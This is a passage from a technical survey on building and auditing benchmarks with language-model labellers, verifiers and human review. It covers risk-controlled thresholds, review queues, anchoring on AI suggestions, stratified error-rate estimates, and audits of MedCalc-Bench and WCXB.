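Fixed-sequence testing lets each test use the full 5%. The builder tests thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The starting threshold must accept enough items to be able to pass, which the builder can check from the scores without looking at the labels.

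*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on the calibration set, testing it once on separate data, and always reporting coverage alongside accuracy. If only accuracy is reported, a verifier that accepts only the easiest 5% of items can look excellent.

### Judges that decline to judge

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied this approach to language-model judges. Their judges choose the better of two responses, and a choice counts as an error if it differs from the human majority. The method, selective evaluation, lets a judge decline to choose when its confidence is below a threshold, and sets that threshold with an exact bound and fixed-sequence testing.

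One way to compute the confidence score is to show the judge model a few past choices by one human annotator, have it predict that annotator's next choice, and average the probabilities after repeating this for up to five annotators. With GPT-4 on one dataset of chatbot responses, this score had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.642 for the ordinary token probability.

Jung and colleagues also arranged the judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, judges first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence is also too low, to GPT-4. Each judge has its own threshold, and the three share the permitted 10% chance of failure. The table gives results on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people and 500 calibration items. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

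| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with the threshold set at 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 with the loosest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with an upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Many builders would choose the third method by instinct, but it missed the target in more than half of the splits. The cascade met the target about as often as promised, though its coverage was two points lower. GPT-4 made fewer than half of the cascade's judgements.

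The guarantee covers only the pairs that the cascade judged. The other 44% have no verdict, and in an extraction pipeline they would go to people. Those items may be hard for people too. In a separate set of chatbot responses, human annotators agreed less often on the pairs that the cascade declined than on those it judged (0.82 against 0.90). *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain judge search the web for evidence and decline only if it is still uncertain. An extraction pipeline could similarly fetch another passage before it sends a field to a reviewer.

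### Sharing the labelling between models and people

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to labelling a whole dataset. It divides the items by uncertainty, using two thresholds. A fast model labels the least uncertain items, a slower reasoning model labels the middle group, and people label the rest. The method searches for the pair of thresholds that makes labelling cheapest while keeping the error bound within the target.

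The table gives average results for two small Qwen3 models, with a target of at most 5% errors and 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Error rate of the slower model alone | Error rate with HyPAC | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 18.4% | 4.1% | 49.4% |
| Zebra-Logic (logic puzzles) | 11.0% | 4.5% | 46.1% |
| MATH-L5 (hard mathematics) | 5.3% | 4.2% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 78.5% |
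| HumanEval+ (programming) | 2.4% | 3.3% | 86.5% |

Zeng and colleagues counted the tokens each model wrote and treated each human label as equivalent to 32,768 tokens, rather than measuring human working time. Because the total includes the models' tokens, a saving of 78.5% means that people labelled at most 21.5% of the items.

The largest savings come from the easiest cases. On MATH-500 and HumanEval+, the slower model met the 5% target without any human labels. On MMLU-Redux and Zebra-Logic, which are more informative, HyPAC saved a little under half of the cost. A simpler version that used one model and people saved almost as much on both.

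The savings also exclude the work of labelling the calibration set. For MATH-500, people labelled about 270 of the 300 calibration problems so that the models could label most of the remaining 200. In total, people may have labelled more than 300 of the 500 problems. A calibration set of a few hundred items is worth labelling only when the rest of the dataset is much larger.

HyPAC's target is also easier to meet than a target for accepted items, because its error rate is measured across the whole dataset, with human labels treated as correct. In the invented example, the 128 silent errors are 1.5% of the 8,500 accepted fields but 1.3% of all 10,000. A builder who publishes an error rate should therefore say which items it covers.

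### When the guarantee fails

The mathematics assumes that the calibration items are independent and come from the same source as the items the pipeline will accept. Extracted fields are often not independent, because a badly scanned page or a confusing table can cause errors in several fields at once.

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from the text of 800 receipts. Only 49% of the fields were correct. Errors clustered within receipts so strongly that the calibration set provided about as much evidence as a set of independent fields half its size. At that rate, a builder would need about 600 fields to get the evidence of 299 independent ones. The table shows the trade-offs between different kinds of guarantee for a target of at most 10% errors, based on 40 random splits of the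 receipts.

| Guarantee | Coverage | Error rate among accepted fields | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| 90% confidence, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, treating only documents as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The first row uses a better confidence score than the others, and the last row limits the average error rate per document. The first guarantee is the weakest because it holds only on average over many calibration sets. A builder has just one, and nearly half of the splits exceeded the target. *LEC* (2025) offers this kind of guarantee for question answering. In one test with a 5% target, its average error rate was 4.97%, which leaves almost no margin for an unlucky calibration set. The last guarantee makes the most realistic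 assumption, but it accepted nothing in almost half of the splits.

Gurram also found that when the same fields were used to train the confidence score and to set the threshold, 12.7% of the accepted fields were wrong, and 95% of the splits missed the 10% target. A builder who trains a score therefore needs separate sets of labelled documents for training the score and setting the threshold.

#### New documents

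A threshold set on one type of document may not work on another. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset, such as news articles, and applied them to another, such as social media posts. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 tests. Adjusting the threshold as new results came in did not help. One method kept the error rate within the target in every test, but it needed the correct answer for every item, including those it had not accepted, and a builder who had those answers would not need the verifier.

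Milder changes did less damage. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on some chatbots' responses and tested them on other chatbots' responses, the cascade still met its target in more than 90% of the splits. When Zeng and colleagues tested HyPAC on increasingly brightened photographs, the error rate stayed below 5%. The saving fell from 41% to 21% because the image classifiers became less certain as the pictures got harder, so more pictures went to people. The danger is greatest when documents get harder but models' confidence scores stay high.

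Benchmark builders have an advantage in setting the threshold because they often have all the documents before they start. Zeng and colleagues point out that a random sample from the collection matches the rest by design. That match is no longer guaranteed when the builder adds papers from a new field or a later year.

#### A changed extractor or verifier

A new model or prompt changes the errors, the scores or both. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that minor choices, such as the model or the wording of the prompt, could shift annotation results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Gurram repeated the receipt experiment with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.610, against 0.845 for Sonnet. With newly set thresholds, the error rate stayed below the target, but the procedures with a 90% confidence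 guarantee accepted at most 0.5% of the fields. A builder should therefore set the threshold again after any change, including an update by the model's provider, and should expect the coverage to change as well.

#### Wrong calibration labels

The bound is only as reliable as the labels in the calibration set. If the people labeling it miss a third of the errors, the true error rate may be 1.5% when the certified rate is 1%. Such misses are likely if the labelers see the extracted value first and it looks plausible, or if a model related to the extractor wrote the labels.

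Labels can also be too strict. Gurram's calibration labels came from an automatic comparison with the dataset's reference values. By those labels, nearly 10% of the accepted fields were wrong, but three people who checked 149 of them found only two errors, or 1.3%. The comparison evidently counted many correct values as errors, so the threshold sent far more fields to review than the target required.

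#### Errors with high scores

Confident errors do not make the bound false if the labellers catch them, because the calibration set contains its share of them, but they can make the target error rate unreachable. If 1.2% of the items with the highest possible score are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate down to 1%, and everything goes to review. Qwen-7B's self-check came close to this in Phalod's test on common misconceptions. Kotte found that models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most errors. When no threshold meets the target, the builder needs a different verifier.

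A guarantee for all fields together can also hide errors concentrated in one type of field. If one in ten accepted fields is a win condition and all the silent errors are in win conditions, an overall error rate of 1% means that 10% of the accepted win conditions are wrong. Separate thresholds for different groups of fields address this, but each group needs its own labelled items. On the receipts that Sonnet read, grouping fields by how well the text supported them raised coverage at 90% confidence from under 10% to 17.1%. On a smaller set of forms, where one threshold already worked, the same grouping cut coverage from 28.0% to 14.9%.

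## What does human review catch, and how are the errors that skip it counted?

Reviewers correct many of the errors in the review queue, but they miss some and occasionally add new ones. A builder who wants to publish an error rate has to measure the errors that remain after review as well as those in items the reviewers never saw.

### A working queue

In *MISLEADQA* (2026), Wang, Chu and colleagues used two models to screen every question for a multiple-choice benchmark against a list of criteria, such as whether the source supports the answer and whether only one answer is right. If either model flagged a question on any criterion, a person reviewed it. The models flagged 266 questions, and the reviewer removed 64 of them. The reviewer recorded a reason for every decision, including decisions to keep a question. The finished benchmark has 984 questions, so the reviewer probably read about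 a quarter of the candidates.

The order of that queue didn't matter, because the reviewer read all of it. It matters only when time may run out.

The reviewer's screen should show everything needed to settle the case. The cases published in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, are a good model. Each includes the question, the official answer, the answer most models chose, the verifier's reasoning and a quotation from an authoritative source. One question asks for the total length of a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The official answer is 60 bytes, but most models chose 52. The quoted standard defines the length as header plus data, so a reviewer can confirm in seconds that 52 is correct.

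For the wrong record in the Alder and Birch example, the screen would show the field's definition, the extracted 84.1, the table with its row labels, and a note that Alder's row contains 79.6. The row labels are essential. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrected a benchmark of questions about long documents and found that values copied from an adjacent row were the hardest errors to spot, because they look plausible and fit with everything around them. The reviewer also needs a link to the whole document, in case the verifier fetched the wrong passage.

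#### A second reviewer

For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two people trained in logic check the reference answers of two datasets. Each reviewed half of the entries and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original answer was correct on 9.1% of the entries in one dataset and 7% in the other, and settled every case by discussion. At least one of them was wrong each time they disagreed, so on average each reviewer misjudged at least 3.5% to 4.6% of the entries, depending on the dataset. One published correction note records the removal of parentheses that the previous reviewer had wrongly added.

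Having two people read everything doubles the work. It takes less work to send an item to a second reviewer when the first is unsure or when an error in that field could change a reference answer. A random sample of the remaining reviewed items should also go to the second reviewer, since that is the only way to learn how often the first is wrong. An expert is needed when the two still disagree or when the document itself is unclear. Some cases will remain unresolved even then, so the form needs an "uncertain" option. Two people who checked 50 of the verdicts in the cybersecurity audit could not settle two of them from the cited evidence.

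#### The log

For each entry, Brunello and colleagues published the old and new versions, whether the old one was correct, whether the English sentence was ambiguous and in what way, and a short explanation of any change. Separating ambiguity from error is useful because an error needs a new answer, while an ambiguous item may need a clearer question. Zhang reworded the question in 38 of 106 corrections. Each correction comes with a note that quotes the page or gives the arithmetic, so readers can dispute the reasoning. For 13 of them, nobody wrote down the reasoning at the time, and the notes record this instead of a justification written afterwards.

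A builder should also log the verifier's score, the model versions, and whether the reviewer saw the extracted value before deciding. The log should include confirmations as well as corrections, because without them nobody can work out how many of the verifier's flags were false.

### Repairing FOLIO and MALLS

Brunello and colleagues checked FOLIO and MALLS, two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic. A model translates each sentence, and a program tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the dataset's. The reviewers read all 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 in MALLS's test set. They found wrong formulas in 117 of the FOLIO entries (42.5%) and 42 of the MALLS entries (42%). One MALLS sentence reads "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." Its formula had the implication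 backwards, so it meant that every relaxing vacation includes those things.

GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, and its creators labeled this part of the dataset human-checked. That label appears to be weak evidence of quality without a description of what the reviewers did.

The FOLIO figure is worse than a per-sentence figure would be, because 73 of the entries are stories of about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole story wrong. Brunello and colleagues estimate that about 18% of the individual sentences have a wrong formula. The same effect occurs in records with many fields, where one wrong field makes the whole record wrong.

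The corrections changed the scores of all three models they tested:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

The gains range from 11 to 23 points, and the best model gained the most. On FOLIO, Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini grew from 2.5 points to 12.7, so the wrong labels had hidden most of the difference between them. Some of the gain may not come from the labels, because the models also received a corrected list of the symbols they could use, which may have made the task easier.

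#### How much reading the verdicts save

Brunello and colleagues then used their corrected data to test a review queue. A model received the sentence, the permitted symbols and the original formula. It answered "yes" (correct), "no" (wrong) or "?" (ambiguous or uncertain). If it answered "no" or "?", it also proposed a replacement. Replies that code could not parse went to the front of the queue, followed by "?", "no" and "yes". Averaged over models and datasets, the resulting formula was correct for 28% of the "?" entries, 51% of the "no" entries and 93% of the "yes" entries. A simulated reviewer worked through the queue and corrected every mistake.

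The table gives the share of entries the reviewer had to read before 90% of the dataset was correct, with Gemma as the model.

| Starting point and order | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas, random order | 76% | 76% |
| Formulas rewritten by Gemma, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Gemma's verdicts and replacements, queue order | 20% | 5% |

The saving comes from Gemma's replacements as well as the queue order. Reviewing 5% of MALLS can raise its accuracy by at most 5 points, so at least 85% of the formulas must have been correct before the reviewer started, compared with 58% in the original. The replacements account for most of that increase. On FOLIO, they must have raised accuracy from 57.5% to at least 70%. If a builder accepts such replacements unread, a model writes part of the answer key, which could favour that model when it is tested. A smaller risk is that replacements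 damage good data. On a third collection, whose formulas instructors had already validated, they lowered accuracy by up to 5%.

Gemma answered "yes" for about half of the entries, and more than 97% of these were correct. A reviewer who skipped them on FOLIO would miss about four errors at most. Other verifiers were less reliable. The 93% average for "yes" entries includes the collection of validated formulas, where a "yes" is always right. Without it, the average is about 90%, so about one in ten of the entries a builder would have accepted was wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the reviewer still had to read 46% of FOLIO and 37% of MALLS to reach the same 90%, even with the best prompt.

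Prompting Gemma to be more suspicious, either by answering "?" at any doubt or by assuming the formula was wrong until it had failed to find a flaw, made the queue significantly worse, presumably because more correct entries moved to the front. Reading the longest entries first was better than a random order but far worse than following the verdicts.

These savings are somewhat overestimated because the simulated reviewer never makes a mistake and every entry counts as the same amount of work. Real reviewers are wrong a few percent of the time, and the entries reviewed first probably take longer than average.

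### How many flags are false

Gemma flagged only about 3% of the correct FOLIO entries, but the share of flags that are false also depends on how many items are wrong, as in the cardiology study. The verifier in the opening example flags 80% of wrong records and 10% of correct ones. If 42% of 1,000 records are wrong, it raises 394 flags, of which 85% are justified. If 2% are wrong, it raises 114 flags, of which only 14% are justified.

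Berriche and colleagues audited 48,662 questions using ten models and found many false flags. They flagged a question when at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on an answer other than the official one, which produced 1,140 flags. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them by searching authoritative sources, such as public databases of software vulnerabilities. It found 238 official answers wrong (23.8%) and 653 correct (65.4%). In 16 cases both the official answer and the models' answer were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain. People reviewed 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46, so the percentages are probably about right.

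Other benchmark builders have also found that many flags are false. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,613 questions about simulated workplace documents. A model checked each question and its reference answer, and three people then judged 50 of the questions it had rejected.

| Benchmark | What raised the flag | Flags checked | Justified | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
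| MISLEADQA | An objection from either of two models | 266 | 24% | 76% |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | Agreement among models on another answer | 998 | 25% | 65% |
| MMEnterprise-Bench | Rejection by a model | 50 | 58% | 42% |

The justified flags on the cybersecurity benchmarks include the 16 cases where both answers were wrong. For MMEnterprise-Bench, Lee and colleagues counted a rejection as justified if at least one of the three people objected. Under a majority vote, the share of false flags would have been the same or higher.

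Even when two-thirds of the flags are false, flagging can still save a lot of work because reviewers check only the flagged questions, which made up 2.3% of the cybersecurity benchmarks. But deleting everything flagged would remove two sound questions for every mislabelled one. Reviewers may also grow careless if most of the flags they see are false, which is one reason to plant a few known errors in the queue and check that reviewers catch them.

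The 23.8% error rate applies only to the flagged questions. If the 238 wrong labels found were the only ones, fewer than 0.5% of the 48,662 questions would be mislabelled. The true share could be much higher, because the method never flags a question if most models chose the same wrong answer as the official label.

### The pull of a suggested answer

A reviewer who sees an extracted value before reading the source may accept it too readily, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured it in an experiment with 410 paid annotators (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025).

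The main task used 200 quotations from conversations in New York about COVID-19. Annotators marked which of 20 labels applied to each quotation, such as "Employers" for someone whose workplace influenced a health decision. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. Three other groups saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, presented as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the form. Each person was in only one group.

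Without suggestions, the annotators' majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, it included 81% to 87%, depending on how the form presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI system made little difference. Highlighting the suggestions increased unanimity the most, with all five annotators choosing 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% without suggestions. Annotators failed about as many comprehension checks with suggestions as without, so they were not obviously less attentive.

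Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against those they chose after seeing its suggestions. If an answer key were built from the assisted labels, much of GPT-4's apparent skill would come from its influence on the reviewers. Other models' scores might rise too. Llama 3.1 agreed more closely with GPT-4 (0.62) than with the unaided annotators (0.44), so moving the key towards GPT-4 probably also moves it towards Llama 3.1.

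The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators took 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though they may have spent part of the extra time answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The task was subjective, and unaided annotators often disagreed with one another, so the experiment shows that suggestions changed the labels but not that they made them worse. Suggestions should have less influence on reviewers of extracted values, who can look up the answer, at least for simple numbers. The influence may be nearly as strong for fields that need interpretation, such as study type or the condition under which one method counts as better than another.

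#### One suggestion, two or none

Showing reviewers one value is the quickest method but also the most prone to anchoring. It is reasonable for items a reviewer can check at a glance, as long as the source passage is next to the value.

A reviewer who sees two conflicting values knows that at least one is wrong, so they can't approve without reading. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing alternatives, or the model's confidence, might weaken the effect, but they tested only single sets of suggestions. Both values can also be wrong, as with the misread name "Taibout" in Yi's medical directories. In Khan and colleagues' clinical-trial study, both models were wrong on about 9% of the disputed responses. The form should therefore include a "neither" option with room to type, and it should not identify which value came from the extractor.

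If the reviewer is shown no suggested value, they extract the value from the document themselves, and code compares it with the extractor's. This avoids anchoring on the extractor's value but takes about as much work as extraction by hand. The work is worthwhile for a calibration set, because the threshold depends on those labels. A compromise is to show the passage but hide the extracted value. The reviewer sees "Alder 79.6, Birch 84.1", types 79.6 for Alder, and only then learns what the extractor recorded. The choice of passage is still a suggestion, but the reviewer no longer has to search the whole paper.

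### Items nobody reviews

Errors in the queue are very weak evidence about errors outside it, because fields are queued for their low verifier scores. In the earlier example of 10,000 fields, 31% of the queued fields were wrong, but only 1.5% of the accepted ones were. The accepted fields' scores are not reliable evidence either, since silent errors also score well.

Searching for suspicious items has the same weakness. Zhang changed 106 (9.8%) of the 1,082 annotations in MMLongBench-Doc after looking mainly at questions that one system had answered confidently and got no credit for. This is an efficient way to find errors, but it cannot reveal a wrong reference answer that the system also gave. A capable system disagreed with about 95 other answers that Zhang could not prove wrong. If all of those were errors, the share would be nearly 19%, and there might be more that remain unnoticed.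 Zhang acknowledges that the overall error rate is unmeasured and that only a random audit would establish it.

A random sample of the accepted items works because each item is equally likely to be selected, whatever its score and however plausible it looks. The auditors should read the source without knowing the verifier's verdict, and preferably without seeing the extracted value.

Lee and colleagues came close to this with MMEnterprise-Bench. Their three reviewers also judged 50 questions that the model had accepted, mixed with the 50 it had rejected, and did not know which were which. None of the three objected to any of the accepted questions. By the same calculation as for a clean calibration set, the upper bound on the error rate among accepted questions, at 95% confidence, is

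1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

The bound is about 5.8%, or some 94 of the 1,613 questions. It holds only if the sample was random, and Lee and colleagues describe the 100 questions only as a subset. The reviewers were also the paper's authors, who may have been more inclined than outsiders to approve their own questions. They judged finished questions and answers, so a plausible answer could have influenced their judgment.

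### One error rate for the whole benchmark

Reviewed items also need an audit, because reviewers miss errors and sometimes introduce them. In 14 cases, Zhang changed a reference answer of "Not answerable" so that it also accepts "none" or zero. If such a change is mistaken, the benchmark accepts a wrong answer and the scoring doesn't reveal the error. One item remained a candidate for this change through two rounds of review. The question called for two more companies with a phone number, and the reviewers thought the document listed none, but an automatic check found one.

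A builder therefore has two groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. If *W* is a stratum's share of the benchmark and *p* is the error rate in its sample, then

overall error rate = *W*(accepted) × *p*(accepted) + *W*(reviewed) × *p*(reviewed).

Suppose a benchmark has 8,500 accepted fields and 1,500 reviewed ones. Auditors check 400 of the accepted fields and find 6 errors, then check 200 of the reviewed fields and find another 6. (These numbers are invented.)

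| Stratum | Share of benchmark | Fields audited | Errors found | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unread | 85% | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 1.275 points |
| Reviewed | 15% | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 0.45 points |
| Whole benchmark | 100% | 600 | 12 | | 1.725% |

The estimated error rate is about 1.7%, or roughly 170 wrong fields. Dividing the 12 errors by the 600 audited fields would give 2.0%, which is too high because the audit sampled a larger share of the reviewed fields than of the accepted ones. Treating every reviewed field as correct would underestimate the rate at 1.3%.

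The uncertainty combines in a similar way:

standard error = √( Σ *W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ),

where *n* is the number of fields audited in each stratum. Here it is about 0.55 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 2.8%. (This approximation is crude with so few errors, and it ignores clustering within documents.) The accepted stratum accounts for almost 90% of the variance. If the builder can afford more audits, nearly all of them should go there, even though the reviewed fields have the higher error rate.

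The same weighting applies when a builder samples some topics or sources more heavily than others. After their queue, Wang and colleagues had two people check each of 150 questions from the 959 in the main part of MISLEADQA, and both people passed 149. They sampled 50 of the 192 questions about people or things that share a name, but only 30 of the 400 about minimum wages. The failed question represents about 4 questions in the benchmark if it came from the first group, for an estimated error rate of 0.4%, and about 13 if it came from the second, for a rate of 1.4%. The unweighted rate is 0.7%.

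### Combining human and model labels

An audit can use the verifier's scores to get more information from each human label. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* They designed it for social scientists estimating quantities such as the share of news articles that lean left, but it works for any average, including an error rate.

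For each item *i*, let *H*ᵢ be 1 if a person finds it wrong and 0 if not, and let *M*ᵢ be the model's estimate of the same thing, such as the probability that the item is wrong. A person reads item *i* with a known probability π*ᵢ*, and *R*ᵢ is 1 if that happens and 0 if not. The estimate is

(1/*n*) × Σ [ λ*M*ᵢ + (*H*ᵢ − λ*M*ᵢ) × *R*ᵢ / π*ᵢ* ].

Every item contributes the model's estimate, and an item that a person has read also contributes a correction. That correction is divided by the item's chance of being selected for reading, so it counts 20 times if the chance was 1 in 20. This weighting lets the item stand for similar items that nobody read. The method uses the data to choose a number λ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much weight the model's estimates get.

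A simple case has λ = 1 and the same chance of selection for every item. Suppose the verifier's scores imply that 0.6% of all accepted fields are wrong. In the 400 audited fields the scores imply 0.9%, and people find that 1.5% are wrong. The estimate is

0.6% + (1.5% − 0.9%) = 1.2%.

The sample happened to contain more doubtful fields than usual, and the method allows for that. On average, the human labels cancel any bias in the model's estimates. If the estimates are useless, their weight, λ, falls towards zero and the result relies on the human labels alone.

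Gligorić and colleagues also choose which items people read. They ask the model for its confidence, use the first human labels to learn how confidence relates to error, and then sample uncertain items more often. They tested the method on politeness, attitudes to global warming and political bias in news, with labels from GPT-4o. The method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than ordinary random sampling to reach the same precision.

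Relying on the model's labels alone worked badly. Intervals built from them were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but across the five quantities estimated, they did so between 0% and 90% of the time. The 0% came from the global-warming task, even though GPT-4o agreed with people better there than on the other two tasks, so good agreement on individual items evidently does not guarantee a correct overall estimate. According to GPT-4o's labels, headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to agree that warming is a serious concern, but the human labels showed the opposite.

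The saving would probably be smaller for silent errors. The method gains precision only to the extent that the scores predict which items are wrong, and accepted items all have similarly high scores. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so errors that the auditors miss still bias the result.

Because the formula divides by π*ᵢ*, every item must have some chance of being read. If a pipeline sends people only the low-scoring items, the accepted ones have no chance, and the method has nothing to correct the model's estimates with. Even a small chance makes the method usable. At 2%, people would read about 170 of 8,500 accepted fields.

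## What happened in benchmarks that were built or audited this way?

Language models did much of the labelling for three recent benchmarks. A model from another company audited MedCalc-Bench, models from the labeller's own family checked WCXB, and a model that had taken no part in the labelling audited RealCompanion. People also read some of the data for each benchmark, but the part they read differed, and this largely determined which errors they could find.

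### MedCalc-Bench

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as stroke risk. It has about 11,000 questions based on 55 calculators that doctors use. GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values each calculator needs, and Python scripts applied the formulas. The builders reviewed the 1,047 test questions by hand. Even so, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or belong to unanswerable questions.

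They found three kinds of error. The last column covers whether a verifier that compares the extracted values with the notes could catch each one.

| Kind of error | Example | Could the verifier catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | GPT-4 recorded the patient's haemoglobin, 17.1, as albumin | Yes, because the notes give no albumin value |
| Wrong formula | The script for a coma scale counted one value twice | No, because the extracted values can all be right |
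| Unanswerable question | A correction for high blood sugar, applied to a patient with dangerously low blood sugar | No, because both extracted values are in the notes |

In the first example, the calculator estimates excess acid in the blood from sodium, chloride, bicarbonate and albumin:

136 − 101 − 5 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75.

The answer key gave a score of −2.75, although the score cannot be calculated without an albumin value. A string search would have missed the error, because 17.1, the number used for albumin, appears in the notes. A table of plausible ranges would have caught it, because no patient can have that much albumin.

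#### Two passes by another model

Ye and colleagues audited the test set with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first pass, the model was given the notes, the question, the label, the extracted values and a description of the formula, and could search the web. It ran five times on each question and flagged the label in at least four runs for 279 questions (26.6%).

In the second pass, the model received only the notes and the question. It could search the web, run code, or answer that the score could not be calculated. Four out of five runs generally had to agree on a new label, and 887 questions received one. Of these new labels, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 marked the question as unanswerable. Together, these two groups make up 27.3% of the test set.

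Ye and colleagues see the similar totals as a sanity check, but it is a weak one because the same model made both passes and similar totals can come from different questions. They acknowledge that one model can misread a scoring rule the same way in all five runs.

#### What the physicians checked

Three physicians who co-wrote the paper worked out the scores for 50 of the 286 disputed questions, mostly from the notes alone. Their answers matched the original label on 10 questions and Gemini's answer on 37.

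These figures allow a rough correction of the 27%. If 40 of every 50 disputed labels are wrong, about 229 labels are wrong in total, or 22% of the test set. The true number could be lower, because the sample favoured the largest disagreements, or higher, because the second pass left 160 questions unsettled and the physicians checked none of the 601 on which GPT-4's pipeline and Gemini agreed. The figures do not show how accurate either set of labels is overall, because the sample included only questions on which the two sets disagreed.

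Gemini's labels were wrong in 13 of the 50 cases. A builder who automatically replaced every disputed label with Gemini's might still have about a quarter of them wrong. Ye and colleagues used the physicians' answers to look for systematic mistakes in Gemini's reasoning and corrected similar questions that no physician had seen.

Some questions have no single right answer. The notes may cover several weeks when the question gives no date, or the formula may depend on the guideline. For example, an older US guideline multiplies a high dose of methadone by 12 to get its morphine equivalent, while the current one multiplies it by 4.7.

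#### The effect on scores and training

Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels. According to Ye and colleagues, those labels understated the accuracy of such models by 16 to 23 points. Some of that difference may have arisen because the tested models made the same mistakes as Gemini, which wrote most of the revised labels and had the same kinds of tools.

Wrong labels also affect models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original labels and one with Gemini's. Both began at 28% on the physicians' 50 questions. The copy trained on the original labels reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on Gemini's reached 51.9%. That gap of 13.5 points is probably close to the largest possible, since the test used the questions on which the labels differed most. On other medical test sets the gap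 was about 1 point.

Revised versions of MedCalc-Bench have since come out, and scores depend heavily on the version used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. Better labels explain only part of the increase, because about 70% of the test material in version 1.2 is different. Anthropic published a score of 54.4% for the same model in January 2026 without naming the version, which Ye and colleagues infer was the original.

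### WCXB

Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, introduces a benchmark for programs that extract the main text of a web page and leave out menus, advertisements and other clutter. It covers 2,008 pages of seven types, including articles, forums and product pages. The labels went through five stages:

1. Claude drafted the title, author, date and main text of each page.
2. Scripts checked the format and compared the draft with the page's code.
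3. Claude Opus agents reviewed every file four times, looking at completeness, the boundaries of the main text, the details such as author and date, and internal consistency. They also made corrections.
4. More scripts checked that short phrases listed as part of the main text appeared in it, and that phrases from the clutter did not.
5. One person reviewed all the changes, settled disagreements between the passes, and inspected files on which the best extraction program scored badly.

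Models from the same family made and checked the extractions, and a person then reviewed files. The person was prompted to look at a file only if a pass had changed it, the passes disagreed about it, or the best program did badly on it. Foley also mentions a final quality check but does not describe a random sample of unchanged files or give an error rate.

#### An error that triggers nothing

Suppose Claude omits a 100-word customer review from a product page with 1,000 words of content. The four Claude Opus passes may all miss the omission, since models are poor at detecting omissions and tend to accept their own errors. The phrase check compares two parts of the same file, so it passes if neither contains anything from the review.

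The low-score inspection would probably miss it too. An extraction program that correctly returns all 1,000 words has a recall of 1 against the faulty label and a precision of 0.9, so its F1 is

2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.947.

That is well above the best program's average of 0.859, so the file would not stand out. A program that makes the same mistake as Claude would score a perfect 1. Mistakes in the author or date cannot trigger this inspection, because the score uses only the main text.

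#### Signs of label errors

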